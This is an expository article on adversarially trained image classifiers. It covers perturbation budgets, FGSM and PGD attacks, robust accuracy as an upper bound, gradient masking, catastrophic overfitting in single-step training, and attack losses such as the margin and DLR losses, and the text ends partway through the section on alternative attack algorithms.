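# Testing adversarially trained models with larger perturbation budgets, different attack algorithms and surrogate transfer

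## Adversarial training and what a robustness score measures

Adversarial training makes a machine learning model harder to fool. Throughout training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway. Researchers have studied this family of defenses more than any other for image classifiers. Because the model trains only on examples that one attack, with one set of settings, can produce, it may learn to resist little else. Researchers test for this weakness by attacking the trained model with larger changes than training used, by switching to a different attack algorithm, and by using inputs crafted to fool another model.

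### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Random noise lowers accuracy far less. Accuracy on handwritten digits was still about 50% under noise so heavy that the digits were barely legible, while adversarial changes more than ten times smaller reduced it to zero.

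Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm.

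Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual budget is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker change all these numbers at once by up to eight each, in whichever direction does the most harm. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 250, the attacker can move red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255, where the scale ends.

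With pixel values rescaled to the range 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by the full eight steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which is enough to change one value by half its range or every value by a little over two steps. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only when its norm and the pixel scale are known. Some papers write 8 and others 0.031 for practically the same budget.

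In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why changes as small as 8/255 per input value can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight. The small changes add up because they all push the sum in the same direction, whereas the changes in random noise mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

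### Training against an attack

The argument leads directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's weights and *x′* the altered input. *L* is the loss, which ordinary training tries to reduce and which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. For the pixel above, the red value becomes 128 if raising it would increase the loss and 112 if lowering it would. The attack needs only one gradient computation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed to be fast rather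 than optimal.

The speed of FGSM made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss on their FGSM versions, generating new FGSM examples as the network's parameters changed. On handwritten digits, the network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% when tested with FGSM, the same attack used in training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what such training should aim for, without reference to any particular attack:

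$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

*D* is the distribution of inputs and labels, and E denotes the average over it. *S* is the set of changes within the budget, and δ is one such change. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which means finding the permitted change to each input that raises the model's loss the most. The trainer's problem is the outer minimum, which means finding the weights that keep the average of those worst losses as low as possible. If the worst loss were close to zero on every input, no attack within the budget could succeed, whatever algorithm produced it.

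Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training substitutes the output of an attack. Mądry and colleagues chose projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The superscript *t* is the step number and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this just means clipping each value to its allowed range. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and recomputes the gradient after every step. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Suppose the red value of 120 starts at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upward. The value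 moves through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, reaches the limit of 128 at the sixth step and stays there.

After PGD has altered a batch of pictures, the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on that batch, then runs PGD on the next batch against the updated network. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this procedure for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum of the loss, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples kept falling.

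### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. A published figure therefore depends on the attack as well as on the model. Write *R*(ε) for the true figure, the share of test inputs that keep their correct label under every change within the budget, and *R*ₐ(ε) for the share that keep it under one attack, *a*. When the attack succeeds on an input, it has produced a harmful change within the budget, so that input counts toward neither figure. When it fails, a harmful change may still exist that the attack missed. It follows that

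$$R(\varepsilon) \le R_a(\varepsilon)$$

for every attack. A second attack can only tighten the bound, provided the evaluator counts an input as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

Mądry and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack matters. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With the same weights and a fixed budget of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each of these three figures is a valid upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy at that budget, but only the lowest is of much use.

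*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the loss measured under an attack is never higher than the true worst-case loss. This one-sided bias is unusual in machine learning, where the loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. The paper called the gap between the measured and worst-case loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and showed that it can be very large. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, a defense called PixelDefend, which tries to clean a picture before classifying it, had a published score of 75%, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. A stronger attack brought PixelDefend below 10% but barely changed the other model's score, so the published scores had ranked the two defenses in the wrong order.

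An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, partly because the search space is vast. Even if each value in a CIFAR-10 picture could only move up or down by the full perturbation budget, there would be 2 to the power of 3,072 combinations. PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point and can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures per dataset. The final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a model robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. The bunching is decent evidence that, on those models, PGD finds what gradient methods can find. They acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum could still exist, and the evidence does not carry over to models with a differently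 shaped loss.

PGD also usually maximizes cross-entropy loss, while robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted label is correct. Suppose one permitted change gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first change has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second produces a wrong label. An attack that maximized the loss perfectly would return the first change and fail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that common attacks overestimate robustness because of this mismatch.

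Better attacks have narrowed the gap between measured and true robust accuracy but have not closed it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, drew on 98 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking, for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The most robust of them classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its true robust accuracy on those test images is therefore at most 75.28%, but how much lower is unknown. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack has no built-in way to tell whether a high score comes from a strong defense or a weak attack. Robust accuracy is also an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a score of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, which may fail at a small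 fraction of the budget.

### What an informed attacker would change

No defense withstands every attacker, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one the claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. In the threat model for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the attacker wants any wrong label, may change each value by up to eight steps, and has white-box access, which means the attack can use the model's weights and gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. A black-box attacker knows less, perhaps only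 the model's outputs.

Even with white-box access, a gradient-based attack can fail if the model's gradients aren't useful. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but the attack can't use the gradients to find them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates this with a published CIFAR-10 model. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, picks the highest, and converts the scores into probabilities for the loss. When the raw scores are very far apart, the correct class gets a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has nothing to follow. The CIFAR-10 model had this problem,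 so Croce and Hein divided all its raw scores by a constant. This didn't change which score was highest on any input, so the model's decisions stayed the same, but its measured robust accuracy dropped sharply because PGD could work again.

Masking is common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven depended on it. Attacks designed to get around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not depend on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack.

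Adversarial training can still produce gradient masking by accident. Training minimizes the loss on examples made by the training attack. A model can reach a low loss, and so score well against that attack, either by becoming robust or by distorting its loss surface so that the attack produces weak examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that both are solutions to the training problem when the training attack takes a single step.

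For this reason evaluators rely on adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of the defense they want to defeat. An attacker who knows that a model was adversarially trained knows that its training concentrated on examples made by one algorithm, within one perturbation budget, using the model's own gradients. The attacker can change each of these. A different algorithm may find adversarial examples that the training attack never produced. A larger budget allows perturbations bigger than any the model was trained on. If the model's gradients are misleading, the attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate, another model under the attacker's control, and run the resulting examples against the target.

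An early experiment in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* varied the budget and the source of the gradients together. The target networks were trained on FGSM examples, and the surrogate was trained to imitate the target's outputs. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and every attack uses FGSM.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Fooled, using the target's gradients | Fooled, using the surrogate's gradients |
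|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Attacks on the network trained at 0.3 succeeded on almost no inputs at that budget but on nearly 30% at 0.4. That alone proves little, because any model gets worse as the budget grows. The network trained at 0.15 gives stronger evidence, because an attacker with full access to it did much worse than one using a surrogate, even though full access includes everything the second attacker had. Following the target's gradients must have missed adversarial examples that following the surrogate's gradients found.

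### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, recommends all three changes. Several of its authors had built or broken the best-known defenses. The guidelines center on a long checklist, and each item is included because the authors knew of several published evaluations with errors it would have caught.

Carlini and colleagues say that a defense should never be tested only with the attack used in training. This applies even when that attack is the strongest one known, because the defense has been tuned against it and it is probably no longer the strongest for that model. The other attacks have to be substantially different. The basic iterative method, for example, is an older attack equivalent to PGD without the random starting point, so running both adds almost nothing. They also recommend at least one gradient-free attack,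 which uses only the model's outputs and should do worse than a gradient-based attack unless the gradients are masked.

The guidelines recommend plotting accuracy against ε and extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every input. A working attack must eventually reach that point, because with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues had found an earlier paper reporting 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which could only mean the attack was not working. Testing with a larger budget in this way checks the attack but does not by itself refute the defense. The guidelines are strict about this difference, since an adversarial example outside the stated threat model may be worth knowing about but does not contradict what was claimed for the defense.

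For transfer attacks, the guidelines advise using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. Good candidates are the same network without its defense and a strong adversarially trained model. Transferred examples are expected to succeed less often than white-box ones. If they succeed more often, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples, and the evaluator should look at the inputs where it failed.

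Carlini and colleagues warned before the list that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expected some worthless defenses to pass every item, and they noted that some of the strongest known defenses, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not. They wrote that following the list without thinking about the particular defense would probably do more harm than good.

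Two studies supported them the following year. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case. They observed that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could end up with a faulty evaluation, and attributed this to the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defense. They proposed a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning as a minimum test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen recent defenses they tested using only well-known tools, although nearly all had already faced attacks that the defenses' designers considered adaptive. They concluded that a proper adaptive attack cannot be automated. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers don't treat the minimum test as a complete evaluation.

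## Models that resist only the attack they were trained on

Models trained with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, have the widest gap between accuracy on the training attack and accuracy on a stronger one. Some of these models correctly classify most FGSM examples but almost no PGD examples at the same budget. Researchers still use single-step training because FGSM needs only one gradient computation to attack a batch of images, while seven-step PGD needs seven.

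### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A network trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. A working attack cannot raise accuracy, and Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the change it makes to an image contains information about that label. Because FGSM takes a single step, the change is simple and predictable, and the network can learn to identify the label from it.

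The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label and instead pushes each image toward the class the network gives the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones, so the model appeared robust.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on a one-step attack. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy against that attack was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an undefended network. When the attack instead took many small steps toward the least likely class, the trained network scored 3.0% and the undefended one 1.8%. Under the basic iterative method, a predecessor of PGD, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one (23.5% against 26.4%). Training on any one-step attack had raised accuracy against every other one-step attack they tried, so an evaluator who ran several one-step attacks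 would have got consistent but misleading results.

### How training can weaken its own attack

Label leaking is one case of the problem that Tramèr and colleagues described in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, that a model can also do well in training by weakening the attack. With FGSM in place of the inner maximum, training looks for the weights that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

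The weights θ determine both the loss on the altered picture and, through the gradient, how FGSM alters it. That loss can therefore be low even when harmful pictures exist within the budget, as long as the gradient at the clean picture does not lead to them. Tramèr and colleagues found that training had weakened the attack itself, since even undefended networks could easily classify FGSM examples made against the trained networks.

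An example with one pixel value shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker may raise the value by up to 8, and the loss peaks at +3 and then falls to almost nothing at +8. The gradient at the clean picture points upward, so FGSM jumps straight to +8, where the loss is low. PGD in steps of 2 moves to +2, then +4, then back to +2, staying near the peak, where the loss is high. With 3,072 values, the gradient can also change direction so much as the picture changes that its direction at the clean picture is useless a short distance away.

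The weight update normally treats the altered image as fixed, so it is not optimized to weaken the attack. But once the weights have changed in a way that weakens the attack, later batches contain almost no harmful examples, and the training loss does little to reverse that change.

### The collapse and the first remedies

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tracked this failure during training and named it catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 first becomes moderately robust. Then, within one or two epochs (passes through the training images), its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, although it still resists FGSM. Their finished network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

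Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget raised the second figure to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Training took about 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes. For small networks on handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues could also compute the exact robust accuracy with a verification method that accounts for every permitted change. At a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, it was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, but it is fragile. With a step of 16/255, the CIFAR-10 network fell to 0.00% again despite the random start.

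Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by varying the size of the changes seen in training. Plain FGSM moves nearly every value by the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes, and PGD examples against collapsed networks tended to contain such changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by altering ten-step PGD training to move every value by the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for the ordinary version, so the lack of variety cannot be the main cause of the collapse.

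They argued instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and that the gradient is more reliable over short distances. FGSM without a random start and with its step cut to 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% they got with random starts. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that random starts let training recover after a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts collapsed several times but still ended up robust, because a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

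Random starts only postpone the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that they delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest perturbation budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy at 10/255 was 0%.

The same paper gave the failure a measurable signature. FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average of

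$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

where η is a random change within the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In plain FGSM training at 8/255 the collapse came around epoch 23. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

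Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a small network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero restored alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low alignment in the training loss. In their tests, it prevented the collapse up to 32/255 but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

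### A collapse recorded batch by batch

These studies mostly compared one epoch with the next, but the collapse happened within a single epoch. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training with much finer records. The network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When logged once per epoch, its accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, with no consistent warning. Across three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

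Every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, Pan saved the network's weights together with a running average of them that spans roughly the last 2,000 batches. The collapse fell between two consecutive saves:

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

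The training attack had become perpendicular to the direction PGD found, so it no longer gave the network harmful examples to train on. In effect, the network was training on clean pictures, which fits the rise in clean accuracy. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the event.

Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that robustness fell over a span of 75 batches. The cosine fell earlier, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop in robustness. About 16% of the images that had been robust also failed early, at least 100 batches before the typical one. These tended to be the images on which the correct class had led by the smallest margin while the network was still robust.

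A second attack can use several steps and still be too weak to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. An evaluator who chose three-step PGD as the independent check on an FGSM-trained model would have recorded the collapse as an improvement.

Pan then asked why training does not correct the damage. For each of 12 pairs of saves around the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights *w*,

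$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and measured the training loss and the robustness along the way, running the training attack afresh at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path. On the paths that ended after the collapse, robustness under PGD-10 dropped by 69–77%, mostly in the last third or so of the way. The collapsed weights did not even have a lower training loss than the robust ones.

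Pan concludes that the network drifts across a region where the training loss is nearly flat, rather than finding a better solution to its training problem. Weight updates follow the slope of the loss, and there is almost no slope in the direction of the drift, so nothing pulls the weights back. Random variation between batches is enough to move the weights away, while a long average of them lags behind.

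The measurements support the flatness better than they support random drift as the cause. Pan argues that averaging cancels the drift, which assumes that the drift has no preferred direction. But Pan acknowledges that in plain FGSM training it does have one, which eventually shifts the average too. Pan does not explain what produces this bias. The flatness may also be less striking than it sounds, because Pan trained with label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. At the strength used, the loss in a ten-class problem cannot fall below about 1.4, and uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a variation of 7.5% either way is a fair part of the range between those values.

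The proposed remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. It did not rescue plain FGSM training, which finished at 38.34% under AutoAttack. Pan therefore combined it with a stronger single-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four runs of that method collapsed without resets. With resets enabled, all four survived and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, but a reset occurred in only one of them. When the threshold in that run was ten points instead of eight, the reset came one epoch later, after the running average had begun to fail, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

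### Fast methods under one protocol

Researchers have proposed dozens of remedies, but the published scores come from different networks, training schedules and data. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods and trained each three times with the same network and settings and no extra data. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are below, with the standard deviation across the three runs after each ±.

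| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.49 ± 0.27% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random starts | 48.27 ± 5.33% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| SSAT | 51.46 ± 0.57% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 2,121 s |
| ELLE | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |
| LIET | 55.97 ± 0.19% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 54.63 ± 0.25% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
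| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17 ± 0.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods score within half a percentage point of PGD training and take well under half the time. These include LIET, which removes label information during training, and NuAT, which keeps the network's outputs consistent around each image. The result does not always hold on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT scored 14.41% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.90% for PGD training.

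Plain FGSM scores 37% here rather than zero because Pan and Yao tested the version of each network that had the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a held-out set. If a network collapsed at epoch 20, they tested a version from before the collapse. This is a reasonable way to use a method that may collapse, but it hides how often the collapse happens.

Selection by PGD-10 accuracy also fails when PGD-10 overestimates robustness. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be linear near each picture, varied between runs by only 3.46 points under PGD-10 but by 25.27 under AutoAttack. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce almost exactly the AutoAttack mean and spread. The failed run must have scored well under PGD-10, or it would not have been selected. This happened in Pan's later study, where one collapsed run kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out pictures to the end of training, but had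 only about 25% accuracy under PGD-50 and 7.5% under AutoAttack on the test pictures.

### Rival explanations

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a planted pattern, the trigger, which makes it give a particular answer. On this account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint trigger for the correct class, and the network develops a separate pathway that responds to it. The network then does well on FGSM examples by recognizing the attack, much as in label leaking. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 runs at 16/255, FGSM training with random starts ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

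Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by penalizing what the perturbations for images of the same class had in common. Training did not collapse, and final accuracy under PGD-10 was 34%. They also noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the others in the same layer. Penalizing these outliers kept training stable in all three runs. Under the same conditions, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, although its designers had found that it did not collapse at that budget. One epoch of training on clean images could also restore a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to recur.

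The successful remedies are weaker evidence for the trigger account than they seem, because random starts, shorter steps and smoother gradients also prevent the collapse, and each supports a different explanation. Some measurements also fit the trigger account poorly. If FGSM perturbations carried a simple pattern for each class, they should resemble each other within a class more than PGD perturbations do. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse, and argued that PGD perturbations are alike because they follow what the image shows.

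Accuracy figures are also ambiguous. On CIFAR-100, a collapsed network scored 39.4% on clean test pictures, 47.4% under FGSM, and 52.4% on pictures with only the random noise from which FGSM starts. The network may have adapted to noisy inputs, with FGSM itself still lowering accuracy a little. The training pictures fit the trigger account better, because accuracy on FGSM examples was at least as high as on clean or noisy ones.

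Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed step length. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and ran FGSM against it with many step sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Any perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 6/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The higher accuracy at 6/255 therefore shows that the longer step jumps over a peak in the loss. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that ImageNet networks trained at one value of ε became robust only at that value, so they drew ε at random for each image. *SORA* also varies the step size, and sets its upper limit by comparing the gradients at the start and end of the step, which training already computes. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before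 accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

These accounts describe the same end state, in which FGSM's direction is harmless and multi-step attacks succeed, but they disagree about its cause. Zhao and colleagues and Teymourian and colleagues argue that the network overfits to something regular in the attack, which lowers the training loss. In Pan's account, the change doesn't lower the loss, but the loss doesn't penalize it either. A direct test would measure whether the training loss, without label smoothing, starts to fall before robustness does.

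Researchers also disagree about where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a few outlying weights form the harmful pathway. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the parts that had changed most, about a fifth of the total, to their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, well below the original 40.9%, and Pan concluded that the damage is spread across the network. The two views do not strictly conflict, because Pan restored whole blocks of weights and the outliers are individual weights, but they make a simple repair unlikely.

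### From one step to several

Single-step training does not always collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, used FGSM to adapt an adversarially pretrained network to new image datasets. Training did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255, and the network was on average only 0.39 and 1.39 percentage points less robust, respectively, than with PGD. When they retrained only the final layer, training remained stable even at 32/255. They suggest that freezing most of the weights keeps the network from reaching the solution in which FGSM stops working.

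Using more attack steps does not rule out a collapse either. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, two-step PGD training also collapsed, but at larger budgets than FGSM training. Ten-step PGD training did not collapse at any budget they tried, up to 16/255. An attack that recomputes its gradient every couple of pixel steps is much less likely to overshoot a peak in the loss. But training still minimizes the loss on examples from one particular algorithm, and nobody has shown that enough steps would eliminate the weaker solution.

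The FGSM experiments show that a model can resist the attack it was trained on and still have no robustness. They don't show how much of a PGD-trained model's score comes from the same effect, because PGD-trained models lack the sudden drop that makes it visible. Any gap between their scores under the training attack and under stronger attacks is far smaller. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a CIFAR-10 model with ordinary PGD training scored 48.35% under PGD-10 and 44.33% under AutoAttack.

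## Attacking with a different algorithm at the same budget

Pan and Yao's PGD-trained model was four points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255, so PGD-10 had missed adversarial examples within that budget. A gap of a few points is normal for PGD-trained models. For some published variants of adversarial training, the gap exceeded 20 points, enough to put them below the ordinary method they were meant to improve.

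### What makes an attack different from PGD

PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in steps of fixed length. An attack that keeps all of these features tends to stop where PGD stops, so the basic iterative method, which differs only in its starting point, adds little. Running PGD for longer often adds little too, because the loss levels off after a few steps, as Croce and Hein found.

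Changing the loss makes a bigger difference. Write *z*ᵢ for the raw score, or logit, of class *i*, and *p*ᵢ for its probability. For a picture with correct label *y*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Following the cross-entropy gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose a three-class model has logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which gives PGD a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but the gradient then rounds to exactly zero.

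*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* proposed a loss based on the margin between logits:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This is positive whenever the model gives a wrong label, so an attack that maximized it perfectly would never miss an adversarial example. Cross-entropy offers no such guarantee. The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, going from −2 to −200 in the example. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference of logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

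$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. The example gives −2/4 = −0.5 before and after the multiplication.

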